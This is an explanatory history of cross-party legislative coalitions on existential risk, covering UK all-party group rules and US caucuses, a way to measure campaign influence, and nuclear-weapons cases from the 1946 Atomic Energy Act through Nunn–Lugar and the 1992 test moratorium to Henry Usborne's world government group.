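# Cross-party legislative coalitions on existential risk: how they were built and what they achieved, 1945 to 2026

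## What cross-party groups are and how their influence can be judged

A cross-party coalition is a set of legislators from rival parties who publicly back the same position or bill, whether or not they form an official group. Since 1945, legislators have built such coalitions around nuclear weapons, asteroid impacts, climate change and, most recently, superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most domains). Scientists started some coalitions, backbenchers started others, and some had a professional organiser from the start. In 2024, for example, the campaign organisation ControlAI began recruiting British MPs and peers as signatories, legislators who put their names to a campaign's statement, pledge or letter.

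An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe worldwide harm, which may fall short of extinction. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. Legislators seldom distinguish between the two terms, and a law aimed at one kind of risk often also reduces the other.

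Elected politicians have weak reasons to work on either. An MP who gets a hospital unit reopened can point to it at the next election, but making a catastrophe in 2060 slightly less likely produces no visible result, and most of the people who benefit live abroad or do not exist yet. There are few past catastrophes to learn from and no cases of human extinction, so legislators must rely on models, near misses and specialists who disagree with one another.

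Existential risks also lack an organised group of voters. Diseases, by contrast, have patients, relatives and charities ready to attend meetings. In a Commons debate in July 2023, the Conservative MP Martin Vickers said that virtually every disease known to man probably has its own parliamentary group (Hansard, *All-party Parliamentary Groups*, 2023). Nuclear weapons are a partial exception among existential risks, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki were past cases and mass protest movements provided organised voters.

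### Groups, rules and money

The usual British cross-party group is the all-party parliamentary group (APPG), a registered but informal group of MPs and peers on one subject. APPGs have no official status within Parliament, according to the UK Parliament web page *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*. Registration lets a group call its activities "parliamentary", display a version of the portcullis badge and book rooms on the parliamentary estate, but it gives the group no power to summon witnesses, introduce a bill or make a minister reply. An APPG can take evidence and publish a report like a select committee, which the House appoints to examine a department or subject, but the report's front cover must state that neither House has approved the contents.

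Parliament gives APPGs no money, so somebody else usually pays for the secretariat, the outside body or staff that runs a group's meetings, research and membership. Charities, trade bodies and lobbying firms all do this work. The non-profit organisation described in Policy Connect (2025) pays for part of its secretariat with subscriptions from members outside Parliament, who may attend but not vote. A good secretariat can outlast several generations of MPs. In oral evidence published by the UK Parliament, Danny Stone of the Antisemitism Policy Trust estimated that his charity had served the group against antisemitism for more than 20 years, and Marisa Heath had run the animal welfare group part-time since about 2008.

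Outside money also made the groups controversial. openDemocracy's *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*, a searchable database, put external donations at more than £25 million over four years. In the 2023 Commons debate, the Scottish National Party's Deidre Brock said that more than half came from the private sector, and that half of the 190 groups openDemocracy had asked for accounts failed to produce them. A company that pays for a group's staff may get to choose the group's speakers and draft its reports, which then go out under MPs' names.

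The House of Commons Committee on Standards, which oversees MPs' conduct, opened an inquiry into all-party parliamentary groups in October 2020. *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023), which set out its final proposals, repeated a warning that the groups could become "the next great parliamentary scandal". The committee had also seen evidence that hostile foreign actors were already using them. It considered banning outside secretariats but decided against it after finding little support for the idea in either House. That decision is important for groups working on existential risk, hardly any of which could function without outside staff.

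The Commons took up the new rules on 19 July 2023, with a start date of 16 October and a deadline of 31 March 2024 for existing groups to comply. Under the old rules, in the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015), a group needed at least four officers, with no upper limit, and had to publish accounts only if it took in more than £12,500 a year. The 2023 rules require:

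- exactly four officers, at least two of them MPs, with at least one officer from the governing side and one from the main opposition party;
- at least 20 members, and a list of them that outsiders can see;
- that no MP serve as an officer of more than six groups;
- that no foreign government provide or pay for a secretariat, although a group may still accept and register other benefits from one.

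A group that receives more than £1,500 from outside sources in a calendar year, in cash or in kind, has further duties. It must publish an annual report. An MP nominated by the Speaker must chair its annual meeting, and at least eight members must attend. All four officers are jointly responsible for compliance.

Chris Bryant, who chaired the Standards Committee, told the House that there were 762 all-party groups, that two officials policed them, and that one member was an officer of 88. Tim Loughton, a Conservative who chaired at least nine, agreed that there were too many but objected that having only four officers might leave an all-party group with officers from just two parties. The number of groups still fell, from 722 in March 2024 to 445 in April, before rising to 535 in May, according to mySociety's *some APPGs are back* (2024). PoliticsHome's *Charities Suffer From APPG Rule Changes*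 (2024) reported that charities found setting up a group "very difficult".

It is less clear whether the rules fixed the problems with the groups' funding. *What have we learned about APPGs?* (2024), by the civic-technology charity mySociety, reports a mixed response when the charity asked the 34 groups on the first register after the 2024 election for the information they now had to disclose. Byline Times (2025) reported that a company could still hide the size of its contribution by paying the secretariat instead of the group, and that look-alike "policy liaison groups" were operating outside the register. The rule on foreign governments was still in force in May 2026, when the MP Nick Smith quoted it from the current Guide in a written answer, *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (House of Commons, 2026).

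The rough American equivalent is the caucus, a voluntary group of members of Congress organised around a subject. It has no formal power over legislation either. Since 1995 the House of Representatives has denied caucuses their own budgets and offices, and its rules bar them from taking private money or services, so congressional aides do the work on top of their other duties. American campaigners therefore have to persuade a member's staff to run a caucus, while British campaigners can run a group from their own office.

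### What a backbencher can do

A backbencher is an MP who holds no post in the government or the opposition leadership. The easiest tool for a backbencher to use is the early day motion (EDM), which MPs sign to show support and the House almost never debates. It produces little beyond a public list of names. A backbench debate takes more work to get, because a committee of MPs chooses among competing applications. It is useful mostly because a minister has to come to the chamber and state the government's position.

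A select committee inquiry goes further, because the committee can call witnesses, spend months on evidence and make recommendations. By convention, the government replies to these in writing. Backbenchers can suggest an inquiry but cannot order one, and those who sit on the committee can press for it.

A member who wants to change the law can propose an amendment to a government bill already before Parliament or introduce a private member's bill. Many amendments are "probing", meaning that the member withdraws them after getting an explanation or a promise. A private member's bill is one introduced by a member who is not a minister. A ballot in the Commons gives twenty MPs priority for debate on a small number of Fridays, but opponents can talk until the time runs out. Such a bill rarely becomes law without government help. The Abortion Act 1967 began as a private member's bill and passed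 after the government found extra time for it. In *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, a review by staff of that group's secretariat, Brian and Hilton (2021) call private members' bills mostly campaigning devices.

In Congress, any member can introduce a bill and collect cosponsors from the other party. Committee chairs and party leaders then decide whether the bill advances, and most bills do not.

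### Why legislators join

*Bridging the Information Gap*, by the political scientists Ringe and Victor (2013), gives the most developed explanation of why a busy legislator would join a group that cannot pass anything. It covers US caucuses, intergroups in the European Parliament and similar bodies elsewhere, all of which it calls "legislative member organizations".

They argue that legislators need to know what a policy would do and who else cares about it, and that they get most of this information from their party and committees. But people who meet every day tend to know the same things, so new information is more likely to come from someone outside the circle. Voluntary groups connect members whom party and committee would otherwise keep apart. A Conservative on the defence committee and a Labour member on the health committee, for example, may have no reason to speak until both attend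 a meeting on pandemics. Each can then pass on what they learn to colleagues who did not attend. These groups work partly because members can easily join and make useful contacts without quarrelling with the party whips.

Ringe and Victor's *Bridging the Information Gap* surveys where such groups exist and then examines two cases in detail, the European Parliament and the US Congress. The research combined interviews with network analysis, in which the researcher draws a line between any two legislators who belong to the same group and checks whether party or committee had already connected them. In a companion paper, Victor, Haptonstahl and Ringe (2013) summarize the book's finding that legislators use these groups to reach colleagues with whom they have no other connection.

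Shared membership gives legislators an opportunity to talk, but a line on the diagram does not prove that they exchanged anything useful, which is why the interviews matter. In the companion paper, Victor and her colleagues expected members who vote in a highly polarised chamber to be more likely to join bipartisan caucuses, because the floor gives them so few chances to meet the other side. If so, a growing caucus may be a symptom of partisan conflict, and a long membership list is poor evidence that the parties are coming together.

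The theory fits existential risk fairly well because responsibility for engineered pandemics or advanced AI is split across defence, health, science and trade, and no single committee sees the whole subject. But the theory is about information, so whether better-informed legislators go on to change the law has to be measured separately.

### A scale for results

Campaigns report many things as success, from a well-attended breakfast meeting to an Act of Parliament. A seven-step scale helps to distinguish them.

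1. Attention. Somebody raises the subject in a speech, a question to a minister or a news story.
2. Named support. Legislators sign a letter, a pledge or an EDM, so that anyone can check who they are.
3. Formal scrutiny. A committee takes evidence or the House holds a debate, and the government has to answer on the record.
4. Text tabled. A member introduces a bill or an amendment, and lawyers and opponents can see exactly what the campaign wants.
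5. Government commitment. Ministers, or in the United States the administration, promise to act.
6. Law enacted. The legislature passes the measure and it becomes law.
7. Law funded and carried out. Officials have the money, staff and legal powers to apply it, and they do so.

The steps are ordered by how close they are to a real effect, not by how difficult they are. A member with a competent drafter can table a bill in weeks, while a serious committee inquiry may take years to obtain, so a campaign can skip step three and reach step four. A result can also return to an earlier step when a new government drops a promise. The last two steps are further apart than they look, because parts of a British Act may wait indefinitely for a minister to bring them into force, and Congress often creates a programme in one law and declines to fund it in another.

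Within the lower steps, it helps to ask whether the campaign prompted each result. Brian and Hilton separate successes that a campaign planned, such as an endorsement it requested, from "independent indicators", such as an unprompted endorsement. An MP who raises the subject without a briefing note is better evidence of influence than several who read from one.

### Did the campaign cause it?

Members readily credit their groups with results. In the 2023 debate Loughton credited the APPG for children with a change in guidance after its report on police searches of children. Vickers pointed out that he had set up a group on freeports and that the government had since adopted the policy. Both may be right. But Vickers's case, as he presented it, is only that the policy came after the group, and port operators, whom he named as an obvious interested party, could have gone to ministers directly.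 Members also don't tell the Commons about the groups that met for years and changed nothing.

An invented example shows why a group's influence is hard to judge. In March, sixty MPs from five parties sign a letter asking for a law to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the material to make a dangerous virus by post. In June, an accident at a foreign laboratory leads the news for a fortnight. In November, Parliament passes a screening law, and the campaign claims credit. Yet civil servants may have drafted the bill the previous winter, and the campaigners may have chosen their demand because they had heard about the draft. Or the minister may have acted because of the accident and never read the letter. The public events would happen in the same order whether or not the letter influenced the law, so their order alone can't show that it did.

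The measure that matters is counterfactual influence, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the campaign. This influence can be partial. If officials would have passed a law anyway, but two years later and without fines, the campaign brought the law forward by two years and added the fines.

Brian and Hilton call attribution "incredibly difficult", since so many organisations press for change on even the narrowest issue. Four kinds of evidence help, and the most basic is timing. If a group called for a law in a March letter, a government draft from January would badly weaken the claim that the letter produced the law. If a minister refused in May but agreed in July, after an accident, that suggests the accident changed the minister's mind, though the letter may have provided a ready-made answer. Timing can also mislead because sensible campaigners choose moments when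 the government is already inclined to act. Brian and Hilton advise others to push for changes they can win, but see no benefit in pushing for things that will happen anyway, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which is which.

Ministers' own accounts, in speeches, memoirs or evidence to committees, can show what they were considering. These accounts are not fully reliable, because ministers thank backbenchers out of courtesy and like to present concessions as their own ideas. An account is more credible when it reflects badly on the speaker, as when a former minister admits to having opposed a bill until a cross-party letter arrived.

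Evidence from a law's wording is harder to fake. If an Act contains an unusual definition that a campaign published first, somebody in government was probably working from the campaign's text. That is good evidence that the campaign influenced what the law contains, but much weaker evidence about why the government legislated. The inference fails if the campaigners took the definition from an official paper, so its earlier history needs checking.

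Comparisons with similar cases come closest to showing what would have happened without a campaign. Suppose a neighbouring country had the same news coverage of the accident but no campaign. If it passed a similar law by Christmas, the accident alone looks sufficient to explain the law. If it passed no such law, the evidence that the campaign mattered is somewhat stronger, but the two countries will also differ in their governments, industries and available parliamentary time.

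## Nuclear weapons in the US Congress, 1945–1992

Congress was the first legislature to face a technology that could kill on a vast scale, and it returned to nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War. It could decide who controlled them at home and whether to fund new ones. Negotiating with the Soviet Union was the president's job, so a coalition that wanted an arms agreement had to persuade the president as well as win votes.

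### Civilian control of atomic energy, 1945–1946

In October 1945 the War Department, whose Manhattan Project had built the atomic bomb, sent Congress the May–Johnson bill to govern atomic energy in peacetime. The bill would have set up a part-time commission on which serving military officers could sit. The Army helped draft it, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and President Truman at first supported it. The House Military Affairs Committee held a single day of hearings on the bill.

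Many of the scientists who had made the bomb then organised against the bill. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that they had tolerated military control of research during the war but thought it unacceptable in peacetime. They particularly disliked the penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaching security. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, however, found the bill acceptable. The objectors opened an office in Washington, spoke to the press and wrote to members, and the physicist Leo Szilard lobbied in person. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that the House committee began overhauling the bill after receiving a flood of their protests.

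The scientists asked for a full-time civilian commission and free exchange of basic research, and they found allies in both parties. Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, used a parliamentary manoeuvre to hold up the Army's May–Johnson bill in the Senate. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy, with six Democrats and five Republicans, and became its chairman. Few of its members knew any physics. McMahon hired the physicist Edward Condon as scientific adviser, and Condon taught the senators the basics while the committee held daily hearings. On 20 December 1945 McMahon introduced his own bill, which at first closely followed the scientists' views. Truman had by then dropped the Army's bill, and in February 1946 he urged McMahon's committee to get legislation passed "with utmost speed" (Truman, 1946).

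The physics lessons had limited effect on the politics. TIME's *THE CONGRESS* reported that after five months the senators still agreed that the United States should keep the secret of the bomb, although the scientists insisted that there was no secret to guard. In February, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened the supporters of military control. Vandenberg proposed giving a military board a say in anything the board judged relevant to defence. After another wave of protest letters, he narrowed its remit to military uses of atomic energy, and the board became the Military Liaison Committee.

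The House went further and put a military representative on the commission. Vandenberg led the senators who refused to accept this, and the House gave way in conference, where the two chambers negotiate a single text. The final law created a commission of five, "civilians all", as TIME put it. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

The scientists got what they wanted on who would run atomic energy, but not on secrecy. The Act changed the section of McMahon's draft on "dissemination" of information to "control" of information, and created a category of "restricted data" that stayed secret unless the commission released it. The maximum penalty for passing on such data with intent to harm the United States was death, far harsher than the penalties the scientists had campaigned against.

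The campaign reached the top of the seven-step scale, since the new commission had staff and money and took over from the Army in January 1947. The evidence that the campaign changed the outcome is also fairly strong, because Congress was about to pass the Army's bill, which had the president's backing until the protests began. But Vandenberg's delay gave the scientists time they could not have obtained themselves, and some legislators had their own objections to leaving the Army in charge. In a history published by the American Physical Society (APS), the historian Donald Strickland calls the movement perhaps the only sustained political activity of its kind by scientists anywhere.

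### Members of Congress for Peace Through Law

The atomic scientists lobbied from outside Congress. In October 1966, Joseph Clark, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, and Charles Porter, a former representative from Oregon, founded Members of Congress for Peace Through Law (MCPL). The group wanted arms limitation, a stronger United Nations and smaller defence budgets.

*Members of Congress for Peace through Law* (Francis, 1977) is the most detailed description of MCPL. Francis, an opponent, wrote it for the conservative Heritage Foundation to warn the right about the group, and drew on the group's own papers. Membership rose from 12 to 175, about a third of Congress, by the end of 1976. The group had a director, an executive assistant and three staff consultants, and a 1976 budget of $130,699, which it hoped to raise from members and private donors. When money ran short, it asked House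 members to put its employees on their office payrolls.

Each of MCPL's issue committees had a staff consultant, and when a committee took on a study, the interested members each lent an aide to help write it. The director, Sandford Persons, said this gave members "a parental feeling for the end product". A committee on military spending under Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator from Oregon, began this work in 1969, and the group had produced forty reports by 1975. The aim was to let members outside the Armed Services committees challenge the defence budget in detail. This resembles the role Ringe and Victor later described for voluntary groups, which was to supply information that members could not get from their own committees.

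MCPL lost most of its votes on weapons. In June 1975 the Senate voted 57 to 32 against cutting funding for the B-1 bomber. Of the 32 senators who supported the cut, 24 belonged to MCPL, as did six of those who opposed it. In 1976 an MCPL member persuaded the House to cancel a naval transport aircraft, but the conference committee restored the money. The group had more success on trade with white-ruled Rhodesia. After six years of work by its members, Congress voted in March 1977 to stop imports of Rhodesian chrome, by 250 to 146 in the House and 66 to 26 in the Senate.

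These figures show that members voted alike, but they may have joined because they already agreed. As Persons admitted, nobody had tried to find out whether taking part changed members' views. He claimed only that it left them better informed and more willing to defend their positions.

Francis also complained that the group was bipartisan without being ideologically diverse, and the membership list supports him. In 1977, Republicans held half the seats on the steering committee but were only about 23 of the 164 members. JTA, a Jewish news agency, had earlier described MCPL as an informal body of liberals from the two parties. Liberals alone could form a cross-party coalition while Congress still had a good number of liberal Republicans. MCPL later became the Arms Control and Foreign Policy Caucus, and it lost its funded staff when the House changed its caucus rules in 1995.

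### The nuclear freeze, 1982–1984

The freeze had far more public support than MCPL did. In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, under an agreement that each side could verify. Churches and local peace groups took it to town meetings and city councils. In March 1982 Hatfield and the Massachusetts Democrat Edward Kennedy introduced it as a Senate resolution, and allies from both parties did the same in the House. Members' own constituents did most of the recruiting. The resolution that members were asked to vote for was a statement of policy that could not bind the president.

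In June the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected the nuclear freeze proposal and instead endorsed President Reagan's plan for Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which aimed to cut warheads by a third. The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982) reported the vote as a victory for Reagan. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the freeze by 26 to 9, with seven Republicans in favour, according to the same newspaper's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*.

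When the full House took up the freeze resolution on 5 August 1982, William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, moved to replace the whole text with one that called for reductions to equal levels, with any freeze to come after the cuts. His substitute won by 204 to 202, according to *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have been tied and the original freeze would have survived. The House then passed Broomfield's version by 273 to 125.

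That November, voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that had it on the ballot, and the Democrats gained 26 House seats. In December the House voted 245 to 176 to remove $988 million for production of the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads. Fifty Republicans opposed Reagan, according to TIME's *Dense Pack Gets Blasted*. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* called it the first vote against a nuclear weapon by either house in memory, and reported that the same fear of nuclear war was also driving the freeze movement. But members objected to the MX partly because they thought its basing plan was absurd, and the next day they refused to cut $3.9 billion for the B-1 bomber.

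The freeze passed the House on 4 May 1983, by 278 to 149, after more than 40 hours of debate spread over seven weeks. TIME's *A freeze vote that wasn't* reported that both sides claimed victory. They could do so because of the amendments. According to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, these allowed the United States to keep modernising and deploying its weapons until a treaty was ratified, and to replace old weapons with new ones of the same type even under a freeze. Another late change would end any freeze that was not followed by arms reductions within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*.

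Twenty days later the House approved money for the MX by 239 to 186, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*. The House has 435 members, so at least 80 must have voted for the freeze and then for the missile. Some may have seen no contradiction, because the Scowcroft commission, which Reagan had appointed, presented the MX as part of a package that included new arms control proposals. But the amended resolution also let members show sympathy with the movement without giving up any weapons. Opponents of the MX tried again in July and lost more narrowly, by 220 to 207, as the Christian Science Monitor's *House vote shows MX support slipping* (1983) reported.

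Republicans controlled the Senate, and Kennedy could get a vote on the freeze only by attaching it to bills raising the federal debt limit, which Congress had to pass. The Senate set his amendment aside by 58 to 40 on 31 October 1983 (Christian Science Monitor, *News In Brief*, 1983) and by 55 to 42 a year later (Voteview, *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654*), and the freeze never became law.

Defenders of the freeze movement argue that it succeeded in another way, by pushing a reluctant administration towards arms talks. Reagan had come to office opposing the SALT II arms treaty. He announced his START proposal in May 1982, two months after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution. In 1983 moderates in Congress used their votes on the MX missile to bargain for a more flexible American position. One result was Reagan's support for a "build-down", in which each side would scrap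 more than one old warhead for every new one it deployed. The Senate signalled support for build-down on the same night it rejected the freeze, so the movement may have made a more moderate proposal attractive to senators who needed something to vote for.

Reagan was already negotiating when the freeze reached Congress. Talks on intermediate-range missiles had opened in Geneva in November 1981, and NATO had promised such talks in 1979. On the night of the first House vote on the freeze, Reagan said his proposals were already part of "serious negotiations" with the Soviets (Reagan Library (1982)). He also rejected the 1983 version, calling it "greatly improved" but saying he still could not responsibly support it (Reagan Library (1983)). The Soviet Union walked out of the talks in November 1983. The treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles came only in December 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev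 had taken power and the freeze movement had faded.

The House resolution could not have brought the administration into negotiations, because they had already begun when it passed. The wider movement may still have hastened START and, through the bargaining over the MX missile, softened the American position. The evidence that it affected the 1987 treaty is much weaker, because the arrival of a new Soviet leader is enough to explain most of what changed.

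### Nunn–Lugar, 1991

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow briefly overthrew Gorbachev, and it was unclear who controlled the Soviet Union's roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons. Les Aspin and Sam Nunn, the Democrats who chaired the House and Senate Armed Services committees, proposed letting the president move up to $1 billion from the defence budget to Soviet aid. The money could pay for food, medicine, converting arms factories and dismantling weapons. They tried to add the plan to the annual defence authorisation bill during the House-Senate conference.

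Aspin and Nunn withdrew the plan in mid-November. The United States was recovering slowly from a recession, and a Democrat had just won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania by campaigning on problems at home. Members of both parties feared having to defend foreign aid, and the White House offered no support. The House approved the defence bill without the plan on 18 November, by 329 to 82 (Clerk of the House's *Roll Call 400* (1991)).

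Nunn tried again within days, this time with Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana. The Carnegie Corporation, a philanthropic foundation, had been funding research by the physicist Ashton Carter and colleagues at Harvard on what would happen to the Soviet nuclear arsenal if the country broke up. On 19 November Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter and the former Pentagon official William Perry to meet the two senators. Two days later Nunn and Lugar invited about sixteen senators from both parties to breakfast, where Carter explained how weapons might be lost, stolen or sold.

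It is hard to say how much the briefings mattered. Soskis (2013) found the recollections of people involved among the most helpful sources for *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a history of Carnegie's part in the law, but those people had reason to remember their own contribution as decisive. Senators were also hearing from the Soviets and from US intelligence agencies. In the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), the Alaska Republican Ted Stevens described meeting Soviet scientists, led by a deputy minister, who had come to ask for help in dismantling weapons. David Boren, the chairman of the Intelligence Committee, spoke of significant warnings from the agencies. The experts probably contributed most by turning general alarm into a specific plan.

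Nunn, Lugar and 24 other senators offered their amendment on 25 November to a minor bill about transferring tanks to NATO allies. The amendment allowed the president to take up to $500 million from existing defence funds to help destroy Soviet weapons, but did not require him to spend anything. Robert Byrd, the Democrat who chaired the Appropriations Committee, told his West Virginia constituents through the Congressional Record that he usually voted against foreign aid and did not regard this as aid. Nunn agreed, calling it a matter of American security. In the debate, each party in effect promised not to use the vote against the other. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, backed the amendment but complained that Democrats had been attacking President Bush for helping foreigners, and the Democrat Al Gore replied that Bush should not face partisan criticism for spending this money.

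The White House had taken no position on the amendment, but Nunn told the Senate that officials did not oppose it and would probably support it after a "resounding vote". The amendment permitted spending but could not release any money, so before the vote Byrd added a request that negotiators on an emergency spending bill, the last one available that year, consider providing the authority to release it. The Senate then approved the amendment by 86 to 8, according to the official U.S. Senate record.

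Congress settled on up to $400 million for the weapons programme, and Bush signed the law on 12 December, less than two weeks before Gorbachev resigned and the Soviet Union dissolved. The programme started slowly. The Pentagon had to take the money from its other programmes, and Congress did not give the programme its own appropriation until the 1994 budget. A critique from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that the programme had done "relatively little" and had turned into a Pentagon bureaucracy.

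That judgement looks premature. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. By 2013 the programme's tally was more than 7,600 strategic warheads deactivated and more than 900 intercontinental missiles destroyed. Not all of this was due to Nunn–Lugar, since the START treaty that Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991 already required large reductions. But the successor states were short of money, and American cash and equipment probably made the work faster and the storage safer than they could have managed alone.

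### Why Nunn–Lugar became law and the freeze did not

The freeze required much more than Nunn–Lugar did. It would have reversed the president's negotiating policy, and it needed the Soviet Union's agreement. If the Senate had passed it, Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed it, according to NZPA-Reuter. Nunn–Lugar gave Bush a power he did not have to use, funded with money that Congress had already set aside for defence.

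The sponsors' reputations helped, but the failure of the Aspin–Nunn plan shows that they were not enough. Nunn was the Senate's leading Democrat on defence both when he lost in mid-November and when he won on 25 November. In between, the sum had halved, the weapons amendment no longer covered food or factory conversion, a Republican had become co-author and experts had briefed the senators. These changes came so close together that nobody can say which was decisive. By contrast, Kennedy, who sponsored the freeze, was one of Reagan's best-known opponents, so Republicans could treat a vote for it as a vote against their president.

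Timing favoured Nunn and Lugar too. In 1983 many members believed a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. By late 1991 Soviet officials were asking Americans to help destroy Soviet weapons, and the danger was that nobody would control them.

The choice of bill only partly explains whether a measure passed. Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill protects it from a veto or delay, but does not help a sponsor who lacks a majority. Nunn and Lugar succeeded with a minor bill for the policy and an urgent one for the money. Kennedy attached the freeze to debt-limit bills that were just as urgent, and lost twice.

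### The 1992 nuclear test moratorium

The following year, a coalition won a much larger demand, restrictions on underground nuclear tests, despite the Bush administration's opposition. The administration wanted to continue testing, and the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, called an attempt to restrict the tests "irresponsible" (Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*). Campaigners had been working for a complete ban for years, including through a 1991 conference on amending the existing test-ban treaty. With the Soviet Union gone and Moscow observing its own moratorium, the argument that the US needed tests to keep ahead had lost most of its force.

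The House voted first, backing a one-year halt to nuclear testing, proposed by the Oregon Democrat Mike Kopetski, by 237 votes to 167 (League of Conservation Voters, *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*, 1992). Hatfield, the Republican who had chaired MCPL and co-sponsored the freeze, was the lead sponsor in the Senate. He worked with the Democratic leader, George Mitchell, and with James Exon of Nebraska, a senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. Exon's support allowed Mitchell to answer the charge that the plan would endanger the arsenal.

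Their amendment was stricter than Kopetski's in the long run but made a concession to the Pentagon. It stopped all tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 for safety and reliability, and banned testing after 30 September 1996 unless Russia or its neighbours resumed. The Senate adopted it by 68 to 26 on 3 August 1992, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*.

Hatfield had attached the test ban to a $22 billion energy and water bill that also funded the superconducting super collider, a huge physics project in Texas, which Bush needed to win in November. The House accepted the Senate's version in September by 224 to 151 (Los Angeles Times' *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*). That was well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so Bush could probably have blocked the ban. But a Republican source told the paper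 that the collider made a veto "politically untenable" (Los Angeles Times' *House Joins Ban on Nuclear Tests; Collider Funds May Prevent Veto*). The source was anonymous, but the administration did drop its opposition on the day of the vote, and Bush signed the bill on 2 October.

The 15 permitted tests never took place. President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. In a statement that Exon read into the Congressional Record in 1996, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary said the moratorium had contributed significantly to American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. O'Leary was defending her administration's policy and Exon his own amendment, but the halt in testing can be confirmed without their testimony. The last American test before the moratorium took place in Nevada on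 23 September 1992, the day before the House's final vote.

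## International networks of parliamentarians against nuclear weapons, 1945–2021

Members of Congress could cut off money for weapons that their own country was building. Most of the world's legislators had no such power, because a few foreign governments controlled the weapons that threatened their constituents. Some of these legislators tried to work across borders instead, first asking for a world government in the late 1940s and later settling for treaties.

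### Henry Usborne's group for world government

Henry Usborne, an engineer and businessman from Birmingham, entered the Commons in the Labour landslide of 1945. According to Wadlow's *Henry Usborne* (2021), he worried that the new United Nations (UN) shared the main weakness of the League of Nations, which could not enforce its decisions. He and other MPs set up a cross-party Parliamentary Group for World Government, probably in 1947. That date appears in *Our Early History* by One World Trust, a charity the group founded, and is also given by Simon Burall, a later clerk to the group. Archives Hub's *The World Parliament Association Papers*, a guide to the movement's records, gives 1945, and The Independent's *Obituary* of Usborne gives 1946. The group had more than 200 MPs and peers in the 1960s, the earliest period for which Burall's history, reproduced in SourceWatch's *All-Party Parliamentary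 Group on World Government*, gives a membership figure.

Usborne's first plan bypassed governments. Ordinary people would elect one delegate per million inhabitants, and the delegates would meet in Geneva in 1950 to write a world constitution. He took the idea partly from the Peace Ballot, an unofficial British poll on the League of Nations in the 1930s that drew more than 11 million votes. He did not expect the Soviet Union to take part. Before his American speaking tour of 1947, the Harvard Crimson's *M.P.'s Plan for World Constitution Receives Airing Here in September* reported that he had started the scheme in 30 other countries.

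The public campaign, the Crusade for World Government, advertised rooms belonging to Parliament as its headquarters until the Commons authorities found out and stopped it (Hansard (1948)). Tennessee sent two delegates to the Geneva convention, but attendance was so poor that the movement "was itself largely ignored" (The Harvard Crimson (1955)).

Usborne got his Commons debate on 28 July 1950, a month after North Korea invaded the South. To make no change, he told the House, was "to face the prospect of human extinction" (Hansard (1950)). He wanted Britain to declare that it would hand four powers to a world authority if there were adequate safeguards:

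- a monopoly of armed force, including control of the Royal Navy;
- control of all atomic energy and weapons of mass destruction;
- the power to raise taxes;
- a world food board to plan the production and distribution of basic materials.

An assembly in India or Pakistan, again with one delegate per million people, would draft the constitution.

Speakers from both main parties praised him but disagreed with him. The Conservative John Tilney wanted a federation of the "free world" and thought a world government might be decades away. James Pitman, another Conservative, supported a central authority but wanted it to consist largely of Europeans, arguing that Africans and Asians would outvote them in any body based on population. Labour's Richard Crossman asked Pitman how those peoples could believe that Britain wanted equality. Gilbert McAllister, a Labour member of the group, would give up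 only the sovereignty needed to keep the peace.

Replying for the government, Ernest Davies called world government "a target for tomorrow, and not for tonight" and said the speakers would quarrel over voting as soon as they started drafting a constitution. Members of different parties could agree on world government as long as they left open who would run it. The debate counts as formal scrutiny, the third step on the scale. It ended without a vote, and the group got no commitment from the government.

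The Korean War made the plan look even less practical. Wadlow writes that Usborne and many of his allies turned to arms control and to UN programmes that both superpowers might join. The group put its hopes in a revision of the UN Charter, which governments were due to consider in 1955. The Parliamentary Group for World Government (1953) sent eleven members to a conference in Copenhagen, where they joined more than 450 delegates from 25 countries to draft proposals. By then the group had a Labour chairman and vice-chairmen from the Conservative and Liberal parties. But in July 1954 the organisers of its next conference told the physicist Leo Szilard that they could not pay his fare because "our till is pretty well empty". The UN never held a conference to revise the Charter.

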